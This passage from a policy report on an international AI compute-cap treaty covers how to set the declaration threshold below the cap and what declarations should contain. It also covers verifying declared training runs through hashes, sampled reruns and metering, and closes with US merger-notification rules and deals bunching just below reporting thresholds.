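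These factors are based on what a developer knows about its own run. A rival government knows less, and the band is mainly for disputes with rivals. If the rival has to guess the utilisation, its estimate of the run's compute could be three times too high. A disagreement about synthetic data could raise that to 5.3 times.

A rival that has seen only the finished model is in a similar position. When Epoch AI estimated models' training compute from their scores on standard tests, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24. Under a treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, an honest analyst relying on that estimate would have accused the developer of using more than four times the legal limit. So a gap of about a factor of 5 between the line and the cap is a sensible minimum if the treaty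 body is to have a declaration for nearly every legal run that a rival could honestly mistake for an illegal one.

### The workplace action level

American workplace safety rules contain a gap of this kind that was derived from measurements. For many airborne chemicals, employers must keep workers' average exposure over an eight-hour shift below a legal limit. At a lower "action level", usually half the limit, they must start measuring exposure regularly and meet other duties, such as training. Leidel, Busch and Crouse (1975) explained the reasoning in *Exposure Measurement Action Level and Occupational Environmental Variability*, written for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a government research agency.

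The difficulty is that an employer measures a worker's exposure on one day and has to draw conclusions about all the others. Leidel and colleagues wanted at most a 5% chance that 5% or more of a worker's days were over the limit. They made several assumptions:

- Daily exposures follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This allows for occasional very high days.
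- One day's exposure doesn't depend on another's, and there is no upward or downward trend.
- The measurement covers the full shift, and its error has a standard deviation of 10%.

Measurement error turned out to matter very little compared with the variation between days. If one ignores it, the method reduces to a simple formula:

highest safe reading ÷ limit ≈ 1 / G^3.29

G is the geometric standard deviation, a measure of how much exposure varies. About two-thirds of days fall within a factor of G of the median day. The exponent is twice 1.645, the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and its top 5%. The first 1.645 accounts for the worker's worst days, and the second accounts for the chance that exposure was unusually low on the measured day.

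With a G of 1.22, the highest safe reading is about half the limit, which is the official action level. But Leidel and colleagues believed very few workplaces vary so little from day to day. For a G of 2, they calculated an action level of 0.115 of the limit. With the action level at half the limit, they put the chance of too many bad days at 17% for a G of 1.3 and 47% for a G of 1.5, far above their 5% target.

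In the real measurements they collected, the median G was about 1.65 for dusts and similar particles and 1.55 for gases and vapours, though these figures mix variation between days with variation within a shift and between workers. With a G of 1.6, the formula gives an action level of about a fifth of the limit. The official level of half the limit therefore looks like a compromise between the calculation and the burden on employers. Leidel and colleagues also considered a separate action level for each worker, but rejected the idea because employers would have needed too many samples.

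Specialists have since changed the methods. The British Occupational Hygiene Society (BOHS, 2022) calls a 1977 NIOSH manual by Leidel and others "pioneering" but notes that it and its successors became outdated fairly soon, as understanding of exposure improved.

The factor of 2 does not carry over to AI, because a training run has one total and no unmeasured days. The procedure behind it is still worth copying, which is to choose an acceptable risk, measure the variation, and calculate the gap. After a year of declarations, a treaty body could compare planned totals with final ones. If the ratio of final to planned totals had a G of 1.3, a gap of 1.3^1.645, or about 1.5, would cover 95% of runs. The exponent is only half as large here because the final total needs no second allowance for a day when the measurement happened to be low. The treaty body could then replace the illustrative factors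 for estimation and overrun with this measured one.

### Step 2: splitting

A developer could also train several smaller models and merge them. If it divides a 10^24 FLOP project into ten equal runs, each uses 10^23 FLOP, and a threshold of 3.4 × 10^23 would miss all of them. To catch every part of a ten-way split, the drafter has to multiply the width by ten. The worst-case width becomes 29, which puts the threshold at about 3.4 × 10^22. With independent errors, the width is 20 and the threshold is about 5 × 10^22.

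The choice of ten is a judgement. Erben and colleagues expect merging to bring diminishing returns, so that a merged model is usually less capable than expected from its total compute. This makes splitting a run into many parts less attractive. But developers have had little reason so far to get good at splitting, and a compute cap would give them one.

A rule that adds related runs together would deal with larger splits while burdening far fewer people than a wider band. To cover a run split into a hundred parts, the band would need a width of 290, which puts the threshold at about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or about $3,400 of training at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's prices. If a treaty has a rule for adding runs together and can enforce it, the drafter can use a factor smaller than ten.

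### Step 3: warning time

Ten thousand H100s, each running at 40% of its peak of 989 teraFLOP (trillion FLOP) per second, reach 10^22 FLOP in 42 minutes and 10^24 in about 70 hours. The table gives the same calculation for other clusters.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 70 hours |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |
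| 700,000 | 36 seconds | 1 hour |

The last row shows roughly the computing power of the largest AI data centre Epoch AI lists, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. A single training run might not use all of it, but even a tenth would reach the cap in ten hours.

A wider band adds little warning time. If a developer reports when its run crosses the declaration threshold, the share of the run remaining before the cap is 1 − 1/width, or 90% with a width of 10 and 99% with a width of 100. On 10,000 H100s, the treaty body would get 63 hours of warning with the narrower band and 69.5 with the wider one. Neither is enough to examine a run and decide whether to stop it, so developers have to give notice before the run starts, whatever the width.

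With 16 chips, by contrast, even a report on the day a run crossed the line would leave nearly five years before it reached the cap, or almost two on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's faster assumptions. A treaty could therefore let owners of very small clusters report later, if it had a reliable way to check that the clusters stayed small.

The notice deadline also affects the width. Erben and colleagues say that one to three months before a run, a developer has a model design and a rough number of parameters, but its compute estimate is still quite uncertain. A treaty that requires two months' notice should therefore allow for a larger estimation error. If that allowance is a factor of 2 instead of 1.3, the worst case for honest error rises from 2.9 to 4.5, and the width with ten-way splits rises from 29 to 45.

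### Step 4: the number of runs caught

The lower the line, the more declarations the treaty body has to read. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that at least 324 models had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. Only 156 met its criteria for a notable model, such as heavy use or a record test score, so a count of notable models alone would miss more than half.

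A rough estimate is possible for other thresholds. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP at about the same date. Lowering the threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 therefore multiplies the number of models by 3.2 to 6.5. The table's estimates are based on the assumption that the same trend holds between those two points and continues down to 10^22.

| Declaration threshold | Width | Models above the threshold, mid-2025 | Models between the threshold and the cap | New models in the band each year |
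|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 100 | 1,050–2,100 | 950–2,050 | 500–1,100 |
| 10^23 | 10 | At least 324 | 220–270 | 120–150 |
| 3 × 10^23 | 3.3 | 130–185 | About 85 | About 50 |

The yearly figures are the least reliable. Epoch AI found only two models above 10^23 FLOP from 2020 and more than 40 from 2023. If the yearly count grew exponentially at a steady rate in between, the total would have reached 60 to 70 by the end of 2023, and developers would then have added about 180 models a year up to May 2025. Some of that increase may be older models that Epoch AI found later. If the pace continued, the total was close to 600 by the end of 2026.

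Many models could also be in the wrong row. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, depending on how much the developer disclosed. It searched most carefully among the largest models, but after identifying 33 above 10^25 FLOP, it still could not rule out that another 22 exceeded that level.

The real workload would probably exceed the table's figures. Developers don't publish every model, and one model can involve several runs that each need a declaration. Developers that now train above 10^24 FLOP would also have to move into the band or stop. More projects would cross the lower line if the treaty used the broad count of chip time for it, which seems best for a line that only triggers a declaration. In the earlier example the broad count was 4.4 times the usual one, so for similar projects a nominal width of 100 would be an effective width of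 about 440.

How many declarations a treaty body could handle depends on what it does with each one. Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors made 200 visits to industry in 2024, which took about 2,200 inspector-days. An organisation of that size could visit the training site of every new model if the threshold were 10^23, but not if it were 10^22. It could still file and compare a thousand short forms a year, especially if software checked the arithmetic and flagged unusual ones.

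Erben and colleagues are much more cautious about capacity. They advise the EU to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the current one covers too many models. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 at various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so a regulator could hardly have used them to plan its staffing. But the EU has to judge whether each model is dangerous, which takes far more expert work than checking whether a declared total is plausible. Their advice applies more directly to a treaty that requires approval for each run.

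### Widths in other agreements

The existing rules provide a check on the results of these steps, as long as one remembers that their upper lines do different things.

| Rule | Lower line | Upper line | Width | At the upper line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace exposure, usual action level | Half the limit | The limit | 2 | Ban |
| Nuclear tests, on-site measurement | 50 kilotons | 150 kilotons | 3 | Ban |
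| Nuclear tests, advance notice | 35 kilotons | 150 kilotons | 4.3 | Ban |
| Military exercises, observers | 13,000 troops | 40,000 troops | 3.1 | One exercise in three years |
| Military exercises, advance notice | 9,000 troops | 40,000 troops | 4.4 | One exercise in three years |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 6.7 | Routine inspection |
| Schedule 2 chemicals | 1 kg to 1 tonne | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | 10 | Routine inspection |
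| Schedule 1 chemicals | 100 g per laboratory | 1 tonne per country | 10,000 | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues, older models | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10 | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues, new models | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 100 | Ban |
| Aguirre; *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 100 | Ban |

Where the upper line limits a single measured event or exposure, the width is between 2 and 4.4, close to the 2.0 to 2.9 needed to allow for honest error in a training run. A width in this range makes sense for nuclear tests because a country gains little by splitting one. Ten 20-kiloton explosions are not equivalent to one 200-kiloton explosion. Governments can split a military exercise, though, as Russia and Belarus may have done despite a width of 4.4.

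When a developer merges models, the computation from their separate training runs adds up, at least partly. This is a good reason for a compute treaty to have a wider band between the declaration line and the cap than the test ban did.

We can also reconstruct the figure of 100 in the AI drafts, starting from the first two steps. Honest error and ten-way splits account for a factor of 29. The remaining factor of 3.5 is a reserve for better algorithms, which would last a little over a year if the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year. The drafters didn't arrive at 100 this way, but the figure is still fairly reasonable.

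### Wide or narrow

The strongest reason for a wide band is that the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. If it fell threefold each year, a run just below the declaration threshold could produce a model as capable as any the cap originally allowed after about four years with a width of 100, two years with a width of 10, and one year with a width of 3. Developers could then train such models without telling anyone. If it fell tenfold each year, even a width of 100 would delay this by only two years.

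A wide band also brings in people for whom the paperwork would be a burden. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) puts the cost of a 10^23 FLOP run at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's figure of around a million dollars at the cap implies only about $100,000. The related chart by Scher and colleagues uses rental prices for newer chips running in a fast number format, which probably explains much of the difference. Either way, anyone who trains at that scale can spare a day to fill in a form. At 10^22 FLOP, where a run costs perhaps $10,000, the developer may be a doctoral student, and a month's wait for approval could be a greater burden than the cost of training. Erben and colleagues warn that low thresholds could hold back research institutions and smaller companies in particular.

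Declarations could also expose trade secrets. For the treaty body to check a run's total compute, the declaration has to include the number of parameters and the amount of data, which Erben and colleagues think companies guard more closely than their utilisation. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their own proposal. Setting the line closer to the cap would expose fewer companies, but it wouldn't protect the most valuable secrets, since those probably belong to the developers closest to the cap.

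A low line is also hard to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a shipping container that holds 100 H100s and looks ordinary from outside, and those chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in 70 hours. Some small developers will also miss the deadline because they don't know about it, and the more of them there are, the weaker a missing declaration is as evidence that a developer is hiding something.

Most of this burden comes from reviewing runs, waiting for approval and handing over details. The duty to report adds much less. A treaty can therefore require short declarations over a wide band and inspections over a narrower one, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for Schedule 2. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, developers could file a short notice for runs from 10^22 FLOP, and inspections and fuller records could begin at 10^23. The treaty body would then have some record of the parts of a split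 run and of small but unusually capable models. Judging by the rates up to 2025, its inspectors would have 120 to 150 new models a year to look at.

If the parties insist on approval for every run in the band, a width of about 30 is easier to defend than 100. It still covers honest error and runs split ten ways, and it would bring in perhaps 300 to 450 new models a year instead of 500 to 1,100. But the treaty would no longer have a margin for better algorithms, so the parties would have to review the line every year and be willing to lower it.

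### Moving the line when the cap moves

The simplest rule is to keep the width constant, so that the declaration threshold moves in proportion to the cap. Honest error and splitting are both measured as ratios, which don't change when the cap does. If the parties lower the cap to 3 × 10^23 FLOP because algorithms have improved, a constant width of 100 would bring the threshold down to 3 × 10^21. Lowering the threshold with the cap is also right in principle, because better algorithms make small runs more capable as well as large ones.

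But this change would increase the workload. On the trend in the table of models, it would roughly double the number of developers above the threshold, including some who spend only $3,000 on a run. The parties could instead leave the threshold at 10^22 and let the width shrink to 30, which still covers honest error and ten-way splits. A second cut to the cap, to 10^23, would leave a width of only 10, and the threshold would then have to fall too. A treaty could set a default width of 100 and a minimum of 30, giving the treaty body some freedom to protect its inspectors from overload.

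When the cap rises, the threshold should rise more slowly. Suppose the parties agree to allow runs up to 10^25 FLOP because safety methods have improved. Raising the threshold to 10^23 FLOP at the same time would end the record of smaller runs just as developers changed their habits, making it harder for the treaty body to tell how fast algorithms were improving. The treaty body could keep collecting short notices for runs of 10^22 FLOP or more for another year or two. The threshold would eventually have to rise, because the number of models above any fixed threshold grows quickly, as Epoch AI points out.

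Erben and colleagues discuss a different kind of moving threshold for the EU, set at a tenth of the largest known training run. They worry that developers couldn't plan around it and that leading companies might time their disclosures to shift it. A threshold set relative to a treaty's cap mostly avoids the second problem, because no company can change the cap by announcing a larger model.

Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing thresholds twice a year and publishing the likely direction in advance, so that developers can plan large training runs, which typically take two to six months. Before the parties lower a cap, they should lower the declaration threshold. If they agree in July to lower the cap the following January, they could lower the threshold at once. By January the treaty body would have half a year of declarations from developers whose runs are close to the new cap. Developers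 with runs already under way in July would need a grace period, perhaps 30 days, to declare them without being in breach.

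## Writing the declaration and acting on it

Besides a cap, a declaration threshold and a counting rule, a treaty has to specify who files a declaration, when, and what it must contain. The procedure described here combines a draft treaty, EU practice and some suggestions. The example is again the run on 1,000 H100s, with 20 billion parameters, 7.1 trillion tokens, 25 days of training and a planned total of 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

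### Who files

The developer knows the number of parameters and tokens, and the data centre operator knows how many chips ran and for how long. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires the state, rather than the developer or operator, to report the runs of every developer in its jurisdiction. A separate article lets the treaty body require operators to declare what their chips are being used for.

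The developer could sensibly fill in the model half of the form and the data centre operator the hardware half. A national authority would then forward both halves, as the UK's does for chemical plants. The two companies would then have to coordinate to give a false total. This protection mostly disappears when the developer owns the data centre, a point Erben and colleagues also make about operators' records in general.

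If a developer in one country rents chips in another, both governments should file a declaration, as the importing and exporting states do for some chemicals. Under the draft's phrase "within its jurisdiction", each government could say that the duty belongs to the other.

### When the duty begins

Under EU law, the two weeks for notifying the Commission can begin as soon as it is known that a model will cross the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate the total compute before the main training run starts, because by then they have planned the run and reserved the chips. If the estimate is above the threshold, the crossing counts as known and the two weeks begin. If it is below, developers must keep watching their compute use and notify the Commission once a crossing becomes reasonably foreseeable.

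A treaty needs both parts of this rule. Planned compute should trigger the normal declaration, and actual compute should catch runs that grow. To decide how early the normal declaration can come, it helps to know what a developer knows at each stage. Erben and colleagues list six "knowledge points":

| Stage | Timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design ideas, the approximate number of parameters, the most compute available |
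| Design | 1–3 months before | The architecture, a rough parameter count, the amount of data |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested settings and a more reliable compute estimate |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration and the chips reserved for it |
| Start of training | Day 0 | Real utilisation |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months after the start | The final total |

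They recommend that a developer give notice when it commits resources to a training run, because by then it is confident of the total compute but has not yet used most of it. Notice at the infrastructure stage would give a treaty body up to a year's warning, but many of those plans will change, and the body would have to process declarations for runs that never happen.

Declaring a run when training starts is too late for logging equipment to be installed, and declaring it after the run has crossed the declaration threshold is worse. If the developer of the example run waited until the run passed 10^22 FLOP and then took the two weeks that EU law allows, the run would have reached about 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP, almost half the cap, by the time the declaration arrived.

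Resource commitment therefore looks like the right trigger for a treaty too, but "days to two weeks" is a wide range. A treaty could also set a minimum notice period, such as seven days before training starts. Many developers would lose no time, because they would file while still preparing the run. A developer that commits its chips two days before training would have to delay the run by five days or plan earlier.

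Some developers keep updating one model indefinitely, so there is no single moment when they commit to the training. Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty to declare should then begin when the developer commits to a programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. A model that receives 2 × 10^21 FLOP a month crosses 10^22 FLOP after five months, so the developer would have to declare it at the start if the period were one year, but not if it were three months.

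### The full report in the draft treaty

Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues asks for far more than a FLOP total. Before training starts, the state must give the treaty body:

- all the training code;
- all the training data, through supervised access;
- an estimate of the total FLOP;
- any further documents the treaty body requests.

The treaty body can refuse the run if it doesn't get enough access to the data. The American and Chinese inspectors both have to approve the run, and they can demand changes first.

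Engineers often adjust a run while it is under way, so the treaty body approves a set of small changes in advance, and the developer reports each change when making it. The draft gives no examples, but lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters, would be an obvious candidate. During and after training, the treaty body can ask for saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, including the final one.

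This list is reasonable for a treaty that also restricts AI research, because inspectors have to read the code to tell whether a developer is using a banned algorithm. But it is much more than anyone needs to count FLOP. And 7.1 trillion tokens is tens of millions of books' worth of text, so in practice inspectors could only sample it.

### A shorter declaration

If the declaration is only meant to settle a later dispute about the total, a page or two would be enough. The entries here are for the example run.

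| Item | Example | Use in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, total and active | 20 billion, all active | Design formula |
| Training tokens, counting repeats | 7.1 trillion | Design formula |
| Chips, with location and serial numbers | 1,000 H100s | Hardware formula |
| Planned hours, with a maximum | 600, at most 660 | Hardware formula and overruns |
| Expected utilisation | 40%, from trial runs | Hardware formula |
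| Number format | 16-bit | Peak speed and the counting rule |
| Data sources | Public text; no synthetic data | Whether to add compute for generating data |
| Starting point | New model with random parameters | Whether to add an earlier model's compute |
| Total by each formula | 8.5 × 10^23 by both | Distance from the cap |
| Sealed hash of the logs | One a day during training | Whether anyone changed the logs later |

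Developers should have nearly all of this by the time they commit chips to a run. The list that Erben and colleagues recommend for that stage includes the cluster's specifications, expected utilisation from scaling experiments, the estimation method, and minimum and maximum durations. The Commission's guidelines require less, namely an estimate to two significant figures and a description of how the developer reached it.

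The sealed hash, the least familiar item, is a short string of characters that a hash function produces from a file of any size. Changing even one character of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. The developer keeps its own logs and sends only the string each day. If a dispute arises two years later, the developer hands over the logs, and the treaty body checks that they still produce the same strings.

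This fixes the main weakness in the original dispute, where the accused state could produce its logs after learning which utilisation figure would clear it. But a hash only shows that the logs haven't changed since the developer sealed them. A developer could still seal false logs, and the treaty body needs other checks to detect them.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers what companies could disclose before their largest runs, including the model's expected capability, which the short form omits. Belfield argues that training time, compute, dataset size and expected capability should be in some proportion to one another, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions. Adding a forecast of a few standard test scores to the form would take little work and would help reveal a model that performs too well for its declared compute.

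### When a run outgrows its declaration

A declared maximum makes it clear when a developer has to update its declaration. In the example the maximum is 660 hours, or 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The developer should file an update as soon as it expects to pass either figure. If it reaches either without having filed, it should pause the run, save a checkpoint and declare again. Pausing wastes little work, because developers already save checkpoints in case chips fail.

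Runs close to the cap also need a fixed stopping point, such as 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP for a developer that measures to within 5%. The example run would go from its planned total to that point in just under three days. On 100,000 chips, that would take 42 minutes. No official could react in that time, so the training software should stop the run automatically at the declared maximum.

An undeclared run that was supposed to stay small should stop at 10^22 FLOP in the same way and continue only after its developer has declared it. Under the strict version of this rule in Scher and colleagues' draft, a state that discovers a run above the thresholds must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the treaty body's approval. The draft treats a developer that reports its own small overrun the same as one that somebody else catches. A treaty should probably let a developer that reports itself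 resume quickly, because otherwise the developer has a reason not to report.

The declaration should list the compute used for initial training and each later stage separately, and keep a running sum for the cap. A single total doesn't show how the compute was divided, and the same amount can improve a model much more at one stage than at another. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's o1, which received extra training in reasoning, with the earlier GPT-4o. A small amount of reasoning training produced large gains in science and mathematics tests, while the same compute spent on more initial training would have changed almost nothing.

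Many later stages will be smaller than 10^22 FLOP, so a developer could add a lot of training without any stage being large enough to declare. The rule could prevent this by requiring an update each time the total added training grows by another 10^22 FLOP. The example model has 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP left below the cap, so it would need at most 15 updates in its lifetime.

If another company does the training, it should file the update and identify the model it started from, ideally by the hash of its parameters, but it shouldn't have to describe the original model again. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that make major changes to someone else's model have to document only their changes and the new training data. A treaty could copy this, as long as the new entry also carries forward the earlier total.

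### Checking a declared run

The treaty body can start by comparing the two estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of 10 as evidence of non-compliance, but that is far too generous near a cap, where a dispute may be over a difference of 20%. The treaty body could instead ask for an explanation whenever the gap exceeds a factor of 1.4, the average difference in the paper's data. Erben and colleagues also suggest estimating chip hours from electricity use. At about 1 kilowatt per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the example run should consume roughly 600 megawatt-hours. A meter reading of 900 megawatt-hours would suggest that the developer used more chips or more hours than it declared.

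Cloud companies already record chips and hours for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable now, though they don't cover developers' own data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes interviews and whistleblower protection among its six layers of verification. Those two measures and the billing records are probably the best a treaty could rely on in its first year.

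#### Rerunning parts of the training

A stronger check is to repeat small parts of the run. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying scientific deep learning, shows how this works:

1. The developer divides the run into segments. For each one it saves the model at the start, a list of the data used, and the parameters at the end.
2. It combines the hashes of these records into a single hash and publishes it.
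3. Only then does a random draw choose which segments to check. The developer can't know in advance which ones it has to get right.
4. The verifier reruns those segments and measures how far the result lies from the recorded one, compared with how far the model moved during the segment.

Suppose the example run has 1,000 segments and the treaty body reruns 10 of them at random, which takes about six hours on the original chips. If the developer hid extra training in a fifth of the segments, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. But if the developer hid it all in a single segment, the chance is only 1%. The treaty body should therefore also rerun the segments in which the parameters changed most or the clock advanced furthest, because a segment that contains days of hidden training is likely to stand out.

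Reruns have to allow for small differences, because honest runs can give slightly different numbers on different hardware. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking outsourced training, starts from this fact. The tolerance has to be loose enough for honest developers to pass but tight enough to catch small amounts of cheating.

Storage is another practical problem. A full checkpoint of the example model takes about 240 gigabytes if the developer stores each parameter and the two values used to update it as 32-bit numbers, so a thousand checkpoints would take 240 terabytes. *SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by selecting segments regularly during training and letting the developer delete the rest. This works for a scientific paper, but a treaty body may want to examine a different segment if someone makes an accusation a year later, so developers near the cap should have to keep everything for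 a fixed period.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that records every training step in a linked chain of hashes and replays about 1% of the steps as training proceeds. It slowed training by at most 19%, which would add almost five days to the example run. In their tests, it caught nearly all substitutions of training data large enough to corrupt a model. The largest model they tested had about 2 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the model in the example run, and they trained it on two chips. Their practical version also relies on the developer being unable to forge or alter a disguised program running on the developer's own machines. This may be acceptable for academic work, but a government trying to break a treaty would have the resources to attack the program.

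Inspectors could avoid that assumption by doing the reruns themselves, but finding a place to do them is difficult. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe partial reruns in a data centre that all sides trust not to leak the code and data, and call this "a tall order". Rerunning segments at the developer's site, with inspectors watching, is easier to arrange but gives the developer more control over the equipment. Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include reruns.

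Even a perfect rerun checks only the recorded training. It can confirm the number of steps and tokens, but not how much compute went into generating synthetic data or training a teacher model. The treaty body also has to know which parameters the training started from, because a developer could start from a partly trained model and describe it as new. Requiring developers to generate the initial parameters from an agreed random number would prevent this.

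#### Independent measurement

Measuring the computation without relying on the developer's records would be better. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's basic software can access them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

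*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without a processor that both sides have to trust. Because this doesn't require new AI chips, it could provide raw evidence for checking declarations sooner. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that most verification methods needed years of research. Sampled reruns have advanced since then, but nobody has shown them working on a large run against a hostile government. Until someone does, inspectors with good access to the site will have to do much of the checking that technical methods can't yet be relied on to do.

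### Secrecy, delay and cost

Companies may object that a declaration reveals their methods. If a developer declares 20 billion parameters and 7.1 trillion tokens, a competitor learns that it uses 355 tokens per parameter, which helps in planning a rival model. Belfield adds that training dates can reveal a release schedule and that total compute reveals costs. He proposes publishing only what benefits the public and giving the rest to governments.

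Under Scher and colleagues' draft, staff get supervised access to training data, the system logs what they open, and inspectors may not take storage devices or data away from the site. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* require filings under EU law to go through a secure platform called EU SEND. These measures make it harder to copy files, but inspectors will still remember what they read, and a secure platform can't control what officials do with a document after they receive it. The draft also shares information about every declared run with the American and Chinese governments.

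The short form could keep more of a developer's information confidential. The developer could declare its chips, hours and total compute openly but send only a hash of the parameter and token counts, revealing the counts if there was a dispute. It would need to add a long random number before hashing, because otherwise a rival could try plausible counts until one matched the hash. The treaty body could not compare the two compute estimates in advance, which seems acceptable for a run at 3% of the cap but not for one at 85%.

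Military and intelligence agencies will object even to declaring where their chips are, though rivals have shared sensitive data before. Under the START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged nearly all the signals their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the equipment needed to play them back. For sensitive sites, the draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. But a government that wanted to hide a training run would choose a sensitive site for it, so lighter inspection there weakens the treaty where cheating is most likely. Scher and colleagues also note that other states might see the different treatment as unfair. If the treaty body can't get enough assurance, the draft requires the chips to be switched off, and an intelligence agency may find that harder to accept than inspection.

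Delay is mainly a problem when developers need approval. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's prices, the example run costs about $850,000, or $34,000 for each day of training. If the reserved chips stood idle for a 30-day review, the wait would cost more than the run. A developer that only has to declare can avoid nearly all of that cost by filing a week ahead and using the chips for other work in the meantime.

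Belfield argues that the paperwork is a small burden because companies already hold the information and the documents cost little compared with the run. This is convincing for the largest developers, which he was writing about, but much less so for a doctoral student, who may not be able to afford to store every checkpoint and slow training by up to 19%. Hashes and reruns could therefore start at 10^23 FLOP, along with inspections. The treaty body would then have little more than the developer's word for runs declared below that level, and if one turned out to be much larger, it would have no sealed logs to consult.

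## Why mergers and firms gather just below reporting lines

A duty to declare gives some people a reason to stay just below the reporting threshold. The Zapad exercises seem to be an example, but there have been only a few, and outsiders could not check the troop numbers. American merger law provides much better evidence, because companies complete thousands of deals a year on both sides of a known dollar threshold, and many of the prices become public. Economists have used these records to estimate how many deals gather below the threshold, how companies get them there, and what happens to competition afterwards.

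### How merger notification works

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR) requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait before closing the deal. This lets the agencies stop a harmful merger in advance, which is much easier than separating companies that have already combined.

The threshold rises most years with the size of the economy. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) sets it at $133.9 million from 17 February 2026. For deals between that figure and $535.5 million, the companies must file only if they meet a size test, which is roughly that one has annual sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million. Above $535.5 million, the size of the companies no longer matters. The filing fee starts at $35,000 and reaches $2.46 million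 for the largest deals.

After filing, the companies usually wait 30 days, or 15 for cash tender offers and some bankruptcies, according to the FTC (2023). If the agencies are still worried, they issue a "second request" for many more documents and data, which extends the wait. The agencies can then let the deal proceed, negotiate changes or go to court. On 2 December 2026, for example, the FTC and several states sued to block Cintas from buying UniFirst, two months after both companies certified that they had complied with their second requests.

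Most filings do not lead to an investigation. Robinson (2026), in *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*, totals the FTC's preliminary figures at 2,555 reported deals in the year to September 2026. For 2020, Aggarwal and Baxamusa, in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, give 1,637 reported deals and 169 investigations, or about one in ten. The agencies investigated about 8.4% of deals less than $50 million above the threshold.

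Companies that fail to file can face a penalty of up to $53,088 a day. The maximum normally rises with inflation, but a memo from the White House budget office, OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, cancelled the increase because a lapse in government funding had left a gap in the price data. The law firm Akerman still gave the same maximum after the largest HSR settlement so far, in August 2026, in which the investment firm KKR agreed to pay $250 million. Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026) reports allegations that KKR altered documents in its filings for eight deals, left out required documents for ten, and did not file at all for two. The Justice Department (2025) put the maximum penalty above $650 million when it sued in January 2025. The settlement still has a court deadline on 22 December 2026.

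In February 2025 the FTC introduced a much longer merger filing form, which by its own estimate tripled the cost to companies of completing it. A federal court in Texas struck the form down a year later. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the court found that the FTC had exceeded its authority and had not shown that the benefits reasonably outweighed the extra cost. The FTC has gone back to the old form, though companies may still use the new one. Gibson Dunn's *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule* (2026) reports that the government's appeal is on hold until 31 December 2026, while the agencies consider a replacement. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update*, the FTC aimed to publish any new proposal by the end of the year.

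The law bans mergers that harm competition, whatever their size, and the agencies can challenge a merger that was exempt from filing even after it closes. No deal becomes illegal merely by being large, so the merger threshold is more like the declaration lines for most chemical plants than like a declaration line below a compute cap. This difference matters little for the study of bunching, because the companies are trying to avoid the filing and the attention it brings, whatever the law prohibits above the line.

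### How to measure bunching

Finding many deals just below a threshold proves nothing, because small deals are more common than large ones anyway. An analyst first has to estimate how many deals there would have been without the threshold. The usual method has three steps:

1. Sort the deals into narrow bands by value.
2. Fit a line or curve to the bands that are some distance from the threshold, leaving out those close to it.
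3. Extend the line across the gap and compare the expected numbers with the actual ones.

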